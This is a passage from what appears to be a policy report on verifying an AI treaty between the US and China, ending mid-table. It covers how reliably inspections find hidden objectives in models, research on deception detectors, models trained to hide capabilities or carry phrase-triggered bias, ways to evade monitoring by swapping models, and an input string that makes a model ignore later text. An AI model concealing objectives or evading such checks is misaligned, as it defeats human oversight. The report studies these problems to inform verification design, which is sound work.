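Showing that a model lacks this knowledge would be most useful for models whose weights might reach outsiders, through open release or theft, because a terrorist group has neither the texts nor the specialists to restore what is missing. Both governments have reason to care about that risk. Such a finding would be much less useful as a limit on the other government. So far, inspectors could vouch for a model's resistance to only a little retraining. The longest retraining that a model is known to have resisted in these experiments takes no more than a day on two chips, far short of the one-year breakout time that negotiators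 sought with Iran.

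## How much assurance would a clean result give?

A clean result should make a government less suspicious of its rival's model. How much less depends mainly on how often the inspection would find a hidden objective if the model had one. Nobody knows that rate for a rival's frontier model, but simple arithmetic shows how high it would need to be for a clean result to be reassuring.

### One inspection in numbers

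Suppose the United States thinks there is a 20% chance that a Chinese model has a hidden objective. When such an objective exists, its inspectors find it 60% of the time. When none exists, they report one anyway 5% of the time. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real inspection. If the inspectors examined 1,000 models under these conditions, the results would on average be:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
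|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| No hidden objective | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Of the 840 models with a clean result, 80 have a hidden objective. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model has one from 20% to about 9.5%. An alarm raises it to 75%, because 120 of the 160 alarms are correct. If the inspectors found 95% of hidden objectives instead of 60%, they would miss 10, and a clean result would lower the chance to about 1.3%.

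The same calculation is shorter with odds, where a 20% chance is odds of 0.25 (one to four):

> odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Here d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. With d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.4 / 0.95, or about 0.105, which corresponds to the same 9.5% probability.

The false alarm rate has little effect on how much assurance a clean result gives. If the rate were 20% instead of 5%, a clean result would leave about an 11% chance that the state is violating the treaty. But an alarm would have only a 43% chance of being right, instead of 75%.

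The assurance from a clean result also depends heavily on how strongly the government suspected a hidden objective before the inspection. The table shows the probability of a hidden objective after a clean result, assuming a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Chance before the inspection | Detection rate 10% | Detection rate 60% | Detection rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 19.1% | 9.5% | 1.3% |
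| 50% | 48.6% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

A clean result gives almost no assurance if the detection rate is 10%, roughly what an AI agent limited to conversation achieved on the narrower behaviours in AuditBench. At 60%, two governments that start with different levels of suspicion can reasonably disagree about whether to worry after seeing the same clean result. Someone has to decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable, because that can't be calculated.

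If inspections were independent, two clean results would lower the chance of a violation from 20% to 4.2%, and three would lower it to 1.8%. But inspectors who return with the same tools are likely to miss the same things. If an objective leaves no trace in the activations for the questions they ask, asking the same questions next year won't reveal it. Three independent inspections would also give an innocent state a 14% chance of at least one false alarm.

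### Why nobody knows the detection rate

To measure a detection rate, researchers inspect many models that they know have hidden objectives and count how many they catch. No such collection exists for a rival state's frontier models, so the experiments use substitutes, often smaller models with planted behaviours.

Some of these experiments are also too small to measure error rates precisely. When Anthropic tested its own audit on five models, the auditor caught all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two harmless models. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about one time in twenty. The result for the harmless models is even weaker evidence, because an audit that wrongly accuses three-quarters of harmless models would clear two out of two about 6% of the time.

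Larger experiments would help with this, but they would not settle whether planted objectives resemble real ones. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack the examples needed to test a deception detector properly. They are interested in strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player's bluff is strategic in this sense, but an opossum's playing dead is not, because the opossum is acting on instinct.

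Many planted behaviours may be closer to reflexes than to strategic deception. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it has probably learned a response to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Inspectors looking for a hidden loyalty would want to find strategic deception. A detector that works on reflexes might also work on strategic deception, but nobody can check this without confirmed examples of it.

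Asking a model to play a deceptive character causes a similar problem. In one widely used set of tests, the model is told that it is a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it could stop roleplaying, it almost always did. A model that treats the scene as fiction may not be deceiving anyone. Other prompts may change what the model believes. When a plausible prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it was reluctant to give up that identity, but it was not reluctant when the prompt told it to "pretend". If Gemini believed the first prompt, it was answering honestly when it claimed to be Qwen.

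Smith and colleagues had hoped to avoid these difficulties by training a model further, first to hold a known belief and then to lie about it, so that researchers would have a definite lie to detect. But training on invented documents doesn't always instil the belief, especially if it is implausible. Training the model to hide the belief also removes the easiest way to check that the model holds it. Smith and colleagues argue that there is currently no way to demonstrate that detectors work on real deception, though they don't claim that the detectors will fail.

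It is unclear whether the experiments make detection look too easy or too hard. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues' finding that narrow additional training leaves detectable traces in a model's activations. A planted behaviour could therefore be easier to find than an objective that developed throughout training. But developers put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into a test model. One researcher has suggested that, compared with what a model says, internal evidence might therefore be more useful for real models than the experiments imply.

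Some objectives may also give a deception detector nothing to detect. *Telling FIBS*, the October 2026 study of probes by Hollinsworth and colleagues, is among the most encouraging recent results. Its researchers asked models about their hidden goals in ways that ranged from polite requests to a fake system message announcing that concealment had been switched off. But those probes look for statements that the model believes are false, and a model convinced that its aim is right may have no need to lie. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) offers formal proofs that such coherent misalignment is hard to detect. The proofs concern the task of predicting every input on which the model would behave unsafely, and they allow the investigator white-box access.

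A state that knew the tests in advance could also prepare its model for them. Mahran notes in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) that models can be trained to hide what they can do.

### Finding one violation and certifying none

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, studied whether a model that knows a secret will ever reveal it, which is a simpler problem than finding hidden objectives. They worked out how much harder it is to rule out every leak than to confirm one.

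Inspectors start with an exact description of the model, a fixed set of permitted prompts and a rule for what counts as a leak. If someone supplies a prompt that makes the model leak, inspectors can confirm it by running the model once. Deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, so no known method always does it quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Certifying that no permitted prompt causes a leak is co-NP-complete. If the usual assumptions in computer science are right, some models that never leak on permitted prompts have no short proof of this that anyone could check quickly.

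Even an honest and cooperative party to the treaty might be unable to provide a compact proof that its model is clean.

The result concerns the worst case, and the proof relies on specially constructed models, so real models could be easier to certify. Feng and Stiller also describe a simplified kind of model that can be certified quickly. Its early layers combine only nearby tokens, and a single final step combines information from the whole prompt. With two such whole-prompt steps, the problem becomes hard again, and large language models typically have dozens.

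Feng and Stiller also ran an experiment on two open Chinese models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They trained each model to memorize invented 16-character secrets and refuse to reveal them. For each secret, they wrote 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four features, such as the phrasing of the request and the format of the answer. The set was small enough that they could run every prompt and learn the complete answer, which no inspector of a real model could do.

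Feng and Stiller tested 48 combinations of a secret and a trained model, and 30 of them leaked on at least one prompt. They then calculated what an auditor would have found using only 256 random prompts. On average, the auditor would have missed every leak in 41% of the leaking combinations. The resulting detection rate of 59% happens to be close to the 60% in the worked example.

The misses came mostly from cases with very few leaking prompts. If w of the N prompts leak and the auditor tries B of them, the chance of missing all the leaks is

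> C(N − w, B) / C(N, B)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With N = 4,096 and B = 256, the auditor misses a single leaking prompt about 94% of the time, and misses all of seven leaking prompts about 64% of the time. Of the 30 leaking cases, 13 had seven leaking prompts or fewer. To have a 95% chance of finding a single leaking prompt, the auditor would need to try 3,892 of the 4,096.

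If an auditor tries 256 of the 4,096 prompts and finds no leaks, they can say with 95% confidence that no more than 46 of the 4,096 leak. Inspectors could honestly report this limit, and it would be quite reassuring for common faults. It would be much less reassuring for an objective that appears only in response to one particular phrase, because the limit does not rule out a single leaking prompt.

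Even running every prompt did not completely settle whether a secret could leak. Feng and Stiller ran the full set twice, once in groups of eight and once individually. One case leaked on one prompt in the grouped run and on none in the other, so the verdict depended on how the computer processed the prompts. An automated search using different prompts also extracted that secret. A certificate would therefore have to specify both the prompts it covers and exactly how the inspectors ran the model.

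A secret is also easier to recognise than a hidden objective. A computer can check whether an answer contains a particular 16-character string, but there is no comparable check for whether the answer served an undisclosed aim.

Reading a model's internals could replace testing every prompt only if the explanation it produced were complete, and present explanations are far from that. Nanda asked how much of a model anyone would need to understand before ruling out deception, suggesting figures from 90% to 99.99%. In the discussion of his essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), one commenter proposed that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models it was meant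 to explain.

Mahran's theory, published in October 2026, adds a limit that comes from the inspectors. If they can't tell two things apart, no test they mark can show whether the model can. For example, inspectors who can't distinguish a workable laboratory procedure from a subtly flawed one can't certify that a model is unable to distinguish them. The same limit applies to a probe that gives the same reading for two different internal states. Such tests can establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but not a maximum.

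This is a mathematical argument from a single author, and its predictions are untested. If it is right, the country behind in AI would get less assurance from inspecting the leader than the leader would get from inspecting it, at least where inspectors rely on their own models to judge the answers. Mahran suggests using several evaluators with different blind spots, which together can distinguish more than any one alone.

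### What the experts disagree about

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known optimistic forecast in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hoped for something like a brain scan that would have a high probability of finding problems in a model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035, the field would have a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models.

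He based this on rapid recent progress. Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and had begun to trace how features combine into steps of reasoning. He acknowledged that much was still missing, since even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do, and the drafters of a treaty would face the same difficulty.

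Nanda's essay was partly a response to Amodei's. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but came to think that neither interpretability nor black-box testing would provide them for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Researchers have no independent record of what a model is doing to check their explanations against. Current tools miss things, and a capable model might learn to make its internal workings unreadable to people. Nanda was not very confident in this forecast, partly because AI systems might speed up the research.

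He still wanted people to use interpretability, because it might catch things that other methods miss. Suppose questioning a model detects 60% of hidden objectives and reading its internals detects only 30%, each with a 5% false alarm rate. If the two methods miss things for unrelated reasons, clean results from both lower a 20% chance that the model has a hidden objective to about 7%, compared with 9.5% for questioning alone. This gain is modest, and it disappears if both methods fail on the same models.

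Nanda's later statements are more pessimistic about fully understanding models and more positive about simple tools. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), he explained that his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now chose problems where it could measure success on existing models. He cited, among other examples, Anthropic's work on models that recognise when they are being tested, in which simple steering had been more effective than complicated methods.

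Amodei and Nanda disagree partly about how reliable a method must be. A method that found 60% of hidden objectives would detect "most" of them, which is roughly what Anthropic was aiming for by 2027, but Nanda could still fairly call it unreliable. They also disagree about whether more progress will be enough. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* takes a position close to Nanda's, arguing that even with much better interpretability, researchers would still have to connect their findings about a model's circuits to claims about its beliefs or intentions. On that view, inspectors could have a full list of a model's features and still not know whether it has an objective at all.

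In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, mainly compare AI verification with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. They describe the two as identical from the outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. Trained experts on either side could check the measurement against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz say interpretability does not yet provide conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept.

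Universal acceptance is a demanding standard that even nuclear measurements haven't always met, as the long American dispute over Soviet explosive yields showed. But engineers can calibrate a neutron detector on a missile whose warheads they know about. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody can calibrate a test for hidden objectives this way, because no frontier model is known to have developed a real one.

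Of the results since Amodei's essay, Anthropic's method of describing activations in words best supports his side, and the weak performance of white-box tools in AuditBench best supports Nanda's. Anthropic's 2027 goal now looks difficult to meet, but Amodei's longer forecast could still prove right.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* compares the estimate that reliable inspection is five to ten years away with forecasts that AI with human-level general abilities could arrive as early as 2027. If both are right, governments would have to decide whether to trust such models before anyone could inspect them reliably.

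For a treaty signed soon, Fujimoto and Benz's assessment applies, and nothing published since contradicts it. Larger blind tests on frontier models could narrow the dispute. To claim a detection rate of at least 95% with the usual 95% confidence, inspectors would have to find the planted objective in 59 models in a row. Even that would establish the rate only for deliberately planted objectives, and only for developers who prepared no better for the inspection than the researchers did.

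## How would inspectors know they were examining the model actually in use?

Even a perfect inspection could not verify compliance if the state showed inspectors a different model from the one it was running. To rule this out, inspectors would have to connect the weights they examined to the answers that the state's computers produce every day. Researchers have plausible methods for this, and engineers are developing the first pilots, but no one has yet built the complete system.

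### Four things to verify

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide the problem into four goals. They assume that each state declares its large AI data centres and what it uses them for.

| What inspectors have to verify | A way to cheat | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared models and outputs came about as the state claims | Show inspectors one model and give users another | Rerunning a random sample of the work |
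| Declared models, data and code have the required properties | Declare the real model and hope nobody finds its hidden objective | Tests of behaviour; interpretability |
| Known data centres do no undeclared work on a large scale | Run a second model at the same site | Devices that record network traffic or power use |
| There are no undeclared data centres | Run the second model somewhere inspectors have never visited | Tracking chips from the factory; whistleblowers; intelligence |

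Interpretability helps only with the second goal, because reading a model's internals can't show whether anyone uses that model or what is running elsewhere.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the easiest way. Baker and colleagues point out that the chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly the chance at the weakest of the four goals. Suppose inspectors would find a hidden objective 95% of the time in a model they examined, but would notice a secret data centre only 10% of the time. The state could run a clean model in the open and the model with the hidden objective in a secret data centre. If inspectors began by thinking there was a 20% chance that the state was cheating this way, a clean result would lower that only to about 18%, even if they never raised false alarms.

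The framework covers only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. Smaller uses could fall within the margin of error. That limit may be acceptable for a model with millions of users, but a model that advises a few generals needs far fewer chips and could go undetected.

### From the inspected file to a live answer

The usual way to identify a file is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same string or reconstruct a file from its string. A state can therefore publish a model's fingerprint without revealing the model, and any later change to the model would change the fingerprint.

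A fingerprint shows that two files are identical, but not which file a computer is running. Connecting the two takes several steps:

1. The state publishes the fingerprint of every model it uses and of the code that runs each one.
2. The inspectors compute the fingerprint of the weights in front of them, on a computer they trust, and check that it is on the list. Then they examine the model.
3. While the model is in use, the state keeps a record of each prompt, answer and computer setting, and gives the inspectors fingerprints of these records.
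4. The inspectors pick some fingerprints at random. The state has to produce the matching records.
5. A computer loads the inspected weights, runs the chosen prompts again and compares the results with the recorded answers.

The state has to hand over the fingerprints before it knows which records the inspectors will pick. Otherwise it could use a hidden model and then have the compliant one write suitable answers to the chosen prompts.

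Inspectors would also need to check the code. Baker and colleagues describe a state that submits code which switches to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. The rerun would make the same switch, so the results would match. They think this trick is easier to catch than hidden functions in software generally, because inspectors need to notice only the switches that happen in their sample.

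Inspectors should examine the version of the model that is in use. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. The rounded model has its own fingerprint and behaves slightly differently from the original.

Similar checks already exist for models with open weights. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses one that tests whether companies other than the developer are running the Chinese Kimi models faithfully. It works because anyone can run the same weights locally and compare the results. With a closed model, inspectors would have to rerun it somewhere the inspected state would allow the weights to go.

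### Why a rerun may give a different answer

The same model can produce different text from the same prompt. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which the Chinese model Qwen-3-235B gave 80 different answers across 1,000 runs of one prompt, even though it was set to always choose the highest-scoring word.

The same model can answer the same prompt differently because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 also leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits but do billions of these additions, and their order can depend on how many other prompts the computer is handling at that moment. Usually this makes no visible difference. But if two words have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the model picks,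 and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

Inspectors can avoid part of the problem by giving the model the recorded answer and computing its scores at every position, instead of having it write a new answer. A mismatch at one word then doesn't affect the words after it. This is also faster, because the computer can process the whole answer at once.

Many systems also choose words with deliberate randomness. One common method adds a random number gᵢ to the score sᵢ of each possible next token and picks the largest total:

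> chosen token = the i with the largest sᵢ + gᵢ

The random numbers come from a starting value, the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can generate the same ones. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses a fixed seed to estimate how likely an honest computer was to pick each recorded token. If the recorded token's total is 7.30 and the highest total is 7.31, rounding probably explains the difference. If the recorded token's total is 4, something other than rounding caused the difference.

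The method was designed to catch thieves who smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, it slowed such theft at least 200-fold with a false alarm rate of 0.01%. It also flags ordinary software faults, so a mismatch doesn't show that anyone cheated.

A comparison that tolerates small differences could miss a small change to the model, such as retraining so light that the scores barely move. Exact reruns would catch such changes, and Baker and colleagues list several ways to get them. The state can record the random seeds, rerun prompts in their original batches, and use integer arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't affect the result.

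In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026, Cankaya prefers to reproduce the developer's rounding errors rather than change its arithmetic. The state would log the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many prompts it processed together. A program could then repeat every addition in the original order, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, but the program is not yet efficient.

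Even an exact match of words isn't conclusive, since two slightly different models can write the same sentence. Cankaya suggests also comparing fingerprints of some activations, which a retrained model would be unlikely to reproduce.

### Monitoring the data centre's cables

A more basic weakness of reruns is that, if the state keeps the records, it can leave out everything its second model produced. The rest of Cankaya's draft proposes a way to prevent this.

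The inspectors would treat a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred, as a sealed unit and monitor every network cable going in or out. The cables carry data as light, and a splitter made of fused glass fibres sends a copy of that light to a recording device. The device computes fingerprints of the traffic and passes only those to the inspecting state. The inspected state stores the traffic itself, along with a list of what each part contains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes such devices for all the cables between a data centre and the outside world.

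Cankaya uses glass because both sides can check it under a microscope. He writes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The design therefore lets each side use its own computers and checks them against each other. (AI chips with confidential computing, a security feature that can certify which model produced an output, might do some of this work, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the current versions.)

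When the inspectors pick a fingerprint, the state sends the original data and its logs to a sealed audit room inside the data centre. The room holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the fingerprint, reruns the computation and looks for breaches of the treaty. All the sets must produce the same result before it leaves the room.

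The inspectors might have to do the rerun on a fast AI chip that they don't trust. In that case, a small trusted computer would send the chip the prompt but not the recorded answer, so a tampered chip couldn't simply return that answer.

Under this arrangement, any answer from an undeclared model that leaves by cable is fingerprinted. If the inspectors pick that answer to check, the state has to claim that a declared model produced it, and rerunning the declared model will probably show that it didn't.

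Much of the hardware exists. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes that automated stock trading networks already use similar recording devices, including at the German stock exchange. But several parts of the design are untested:

- Logins, file transfers and other traffic travel along the same cables as prompts and answers. Nobody knows how much of this traffic a rerun could account for.
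- A treaty would probably need a device, with its functions built into the circuitry, that removes signals hidden in the timing and addressing of network traffic. The most advanced one that Cankaya found is reprogrammable, which makes it easier to tamper with.
- The two sides would need a secure way to raise an alarm when their computers disagree, and a safe way to install and power each other's equipment.
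- Checking what an answer was for requires judgement, probably by an AI inspector, and someone could plant text in the records to mislead it.

A state could also send data out by radio, sound or the power supply instead of the cables. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to hold such leaks below a few thousand bits a second, but not to eliminate them. Even 1,000 bits a second is about 11 megabytes a day, or nearly two million words of plain text. A hidden model couldn't serve the public through such a channel, but it could advise a ministry.

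Monitoring training would be harder than monitoring use, because the chips exchange far more data and the sealed unit might have to include the whole data centre.

The field is small. About 40 people attended the workshop that Cankaya reported on. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two practical efforts. Amodo is building a pilot that combines cable monitoring with the reruns described in *DiFR* on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

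Until such equipment is ready, inspectors could rely more on what staff tell them. Secretly switching models would require help from the engineers who run them, and Google listed 1,254 contributors to one of its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest confidential interviews and rewards for whistleblowers, but warn that a state could tell only a few loyal staff about the switch.

### What 300 checks can show

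Inspectors don't need to rerun everything. Suppose a share p of all outputs came from an undeclared model, and a rerun always exposes such an output. The chance that n random checks all pass is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident, inspectors find the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 300 random checks all pass, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the outputs came from an undeclared model. With 1,000 checks the limit is 0.3%, and with 10,000 it is 0.03%. As in an opinion poll, these limits depend on the number of checks and hardly at all on the total number of outputs.

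Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips handling about 17 billion requests a day. At that scale, inspectors could run 300 checks in a day, find nothing wrong, and still miss 170 million undeclared answers, or 1 per cent of the total. With 10,000 clean checks, they could still miss about 5 million.

The period over which checks are spread also matters. If inspectors spread 300 checks over a year, a state that used its hidden model for everything on a single day would escape detection 44% of the time. If they made 300 checks every month, a state that used it for 1% of its work would escape the first month about 5% of the time, and two months in a row about 0.2% of the time. Cankaya's design depends on this deterrence, since a state cheating in secret has to avoid detection every time.

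Reruns are also imperfect. If they expose only half of the undeclared outputs, the limit doubles to 6/n. If each check has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 checks on an honest state have about a 63% chance of producing at least one.

The rule doesn't limit what the declared model might do with a rare input. Suppose the model favours its own government whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. A rerun with the same weights and prompt produces the same biased answer, so the check passes. The inspectors could also read the sampled answers for signs of bias, but if the phrase appears in one request in a million, 300 checks would have only about a 0.03% chance of including it. If the state saved the phrase for a crisis, no answer produced before then would be biased, and only examining the model itself could reveal the bias.

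### When to inspect again

A clean result applies to one set of weights, used with particular instructions and tools. The state could change any of these the next day.

If the state retrains the model, the fingerprint changes. A full inspection after every change would be impractical because developers keep adjusting their models and some let customers retrain copies, so a single model can have thousands of versions. Baker and colleagues suggest testing models at regular intervals of training computation or benchmark performance. For small changes in between, inspectors could compare the new version with the one they examined. They should measure the total change since the last full inspection. Otherwise, the state could make a large change in many small steps.

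The weapons clause would need a stricter trigger, because a little retraining can restore knowledge that a developer has removed. Any retraining on the restricted subjects should probably count, so inspectors would need some record of the training data. One of Cankaya's example rules would have states submit fingerprints of every checkpoint, and of the data used between checkpoints, during and after training.

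Such a rule would also help inspectors compare a model with an earlier version, because the state couldn't invent a clean checkpoint afterwards. It could still have submitted a false one at the time. To catch that, inspectors could pick two consecutive checkpoints at random and repeat the training from the first to see whether it produces the second.

Giving a model new standing instructions, web search or a library of documents can change what it does without changing its fingerprint. Cankaya's example rules therefore cover both the model and the software around it, and require approval before anyone uses either, even inside the company. The reruns would help enforce this, because the computer can't reproduce an answer without everything the model read. If inspectors sampled an answer based on a weapons manual, the manual would have to go into the audit room too.

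A treaty might use triggers like these:

| Change | How inspectors would learn of it | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | New fingerprint | Compare with the inspected version; inspect fully above an agreed limit, or after any training on weapons subjects |
| Rounding the weights | New fingerprint | Repeat some of the tests on the rounded version |
| New standing instructions | Declaration, or the sampled records | Repeat the tests of behaviour with those instructions |
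| New tools or documents | Declaration, or the sampled records | Repeat the weapons tests with the tools connected |
| Better inspection methods | Their own research | Examine the same model again |

The last trigger would apply even if the state had changed nothing. Cankaya wants states to keep their traffic records so that inspectors can search them again with newer software, which a cheat would find hard to anticipate. Likewise, if the treaty required states to keep the weights of every model they had used, including retired ones, a model that passed inspection in 2027 could fail in 2032. Storage would not be a serious obstacle, since a trillion weights at two bytes each would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte disk drive.

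## What would the inspected state give away?

The worst thing an inspected state could give away is a copy of the model's weights. It could also give away, in descending order of severity, the methods used to build the model, material for training an imitation, knowledge of how to attack the model, and traces of its government's own data. This ranking is a judgement, and against a rival as capable as the United States or China, the methods could matter as much as the weights. How much the state gives away depends mostly on the access it grants.

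### The weights

Developers spend far more on creating the weights than on using them. RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights would pay only to run the model. The thief would also need the architecture, the plan of how the model's parts fit together, but the structure of the weights may reveal it.

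RAND counts 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Most involve some kind of intrusion, but the list also includes access that the organisation has approved, which inspectors would have. Once inside, they could bribe an employee or plant a device, such as a $180 USB cable RAND mentions that gives an outsider full control of a computer. The list also includes extra copies with weaker protection, and the state might create one when it prepares the model for inspection.

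A model's size gives some protection against copying if inspectors work on the developer's machines. A model with a trillion weights would take about 170 years to copy through a hidden channel carrying 3,000 bits a second, roughly the limit on leaks that Cankaya considers realistic. But a pocket-sized drive could hold the whole model, so physical security also matters.

Some of this risk exists without a treaty. RAND defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing the second level and moving into the third. If so, a determined rival might be able to steal the weights anyway, and inspection would add less risk than it first appears. But according to RAND, even the most advanced states seldom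 mount such operations. Inspectors would come regularly.

### How the developer built the model

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's analysis to the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are harder to guard than weights because they also exist in documents, in code and in people's heads. Experts at their workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Ten pages of notes would pass through the 3,000-bit-per-second channel in about 80 seconds.

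Inspectors would learn some sensitive information in the course of their work. From a model's activations, they could see how many there are at each layer. Circuit tracing requires a detailed plan of the architecture, and retraining goes much faster with the developer's settings. Earlier checkpoints show how training progressed, and the training data shows what the developer thought worth including. The logs needed to rerun a model's answers exactly would show how the developer divides the work among its chips.

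Better methods reduce the need for computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times as much computation for the same result. A country short of chips would therefore gain a lot from a rival's methods, and could use them in every later model.

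Some methods aren't worth stealing because they give an advantage for only a few weeks before somebody else discovers them. A state needs chips, data and engineers to make much use of the others, and both the United States and China have them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that some insights have more strategic value than any single model.

### Material for training a copy

In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another. Written answers are enough to begin with, but the scores behind them are more informative. The copy can learn from the scores by minimising

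> −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the original model gives to token i and qᵢ is the copy's. From the text alone, the copy learns that the original wrote "Paris". From the scores, it also learns that "Lyon" was a distant second and "banana" was out of the question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position provides 100,000 numbers to imitate instead of one word.

The raw scores also reveal the length of the model's last list of activations, because the model computes the scores by multiplying that list by the output matrix. If the list has 10,000 numbers, at most 10,000 lists of scores can be linearly independent, however many somebody collects. Anyone with enough complete lists of scores can therefore work out the length with a standard calculation.

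Activations contain even more information. Training a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a frontier model might take 80 terabytes of activations, 40 times the size of a file holding a trillion weights. A rival that took this data home could use it to train a copy to reproduce the original's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

The two countries are already in dispute over copying models through their outputs. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that American authorities have endorsed industry reports that Chinese developers stole AI models, and that the State Department has told embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models. The scale is hard to judge because he gives no figures and the companies making such accusations compete with the accused. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute part of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's success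 to distillation from reasoning models. They also warn that its low reported cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run.

Giving inspectors black-box access to a model already on sale would give away little more than selling it does. MacCarthy reports that Chinese researchers commonly use American models through overseas proxies. The state would give away more if it had never released the model, or if inspectors received scores and activations that no customer sees.

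### How to attack the model

Inspectors who search for inputs that make a model misbehave may find some that their own government could later use against the inspected state. Suppose the model sorts incoming reports for a ministry, and inspectors find a string of words that makes it ignore whatever follows. This flaw is not a hidden objective, so the treaty might not require them to report it. The inspecting state would then have a reason to keep the string secret and save it for a crisis.

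Black-box testing can find such weaknesses, but gradients allow a more systematic search. What inspectors learn may also apply to other models. Developers build several products from one base model, so an attack that works on the civilian version might also work on a military one.

### Government and military data

Models can memorise parts of their training text and repeat them. Some of Feng and Stiller's models did this even after being trained to refuse. If a government has retrained a model on intelligence reports, inspectors who question the model thoroughly might extract pieces of the reports. Access to the training data would expose the reports directly.

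Checking which model is in use creates another risk, because it involves records of real conversations. If 1% of a model's answers go to government offices, a random sample of 300 would include about three of those. The state would have to bring the original prompts for the sampled answers, and any documents the model had read, to wherever the rerun takes place.

Even dull technical records can be revealing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes what a rival could infer from the records a state releases to show that it is keeping to limits on computing. A series of reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages may show how reliable a country's chips are. The rival can combine these records with satellite images and hiring data, or store them until it has better software. A state deciding what to release would have to guess what its rival's AI will be able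 to work out from those records in several years.

The losses grow with access, but not evenly:

| What inspectors receive | What the state mainly exposes |
|---|---|
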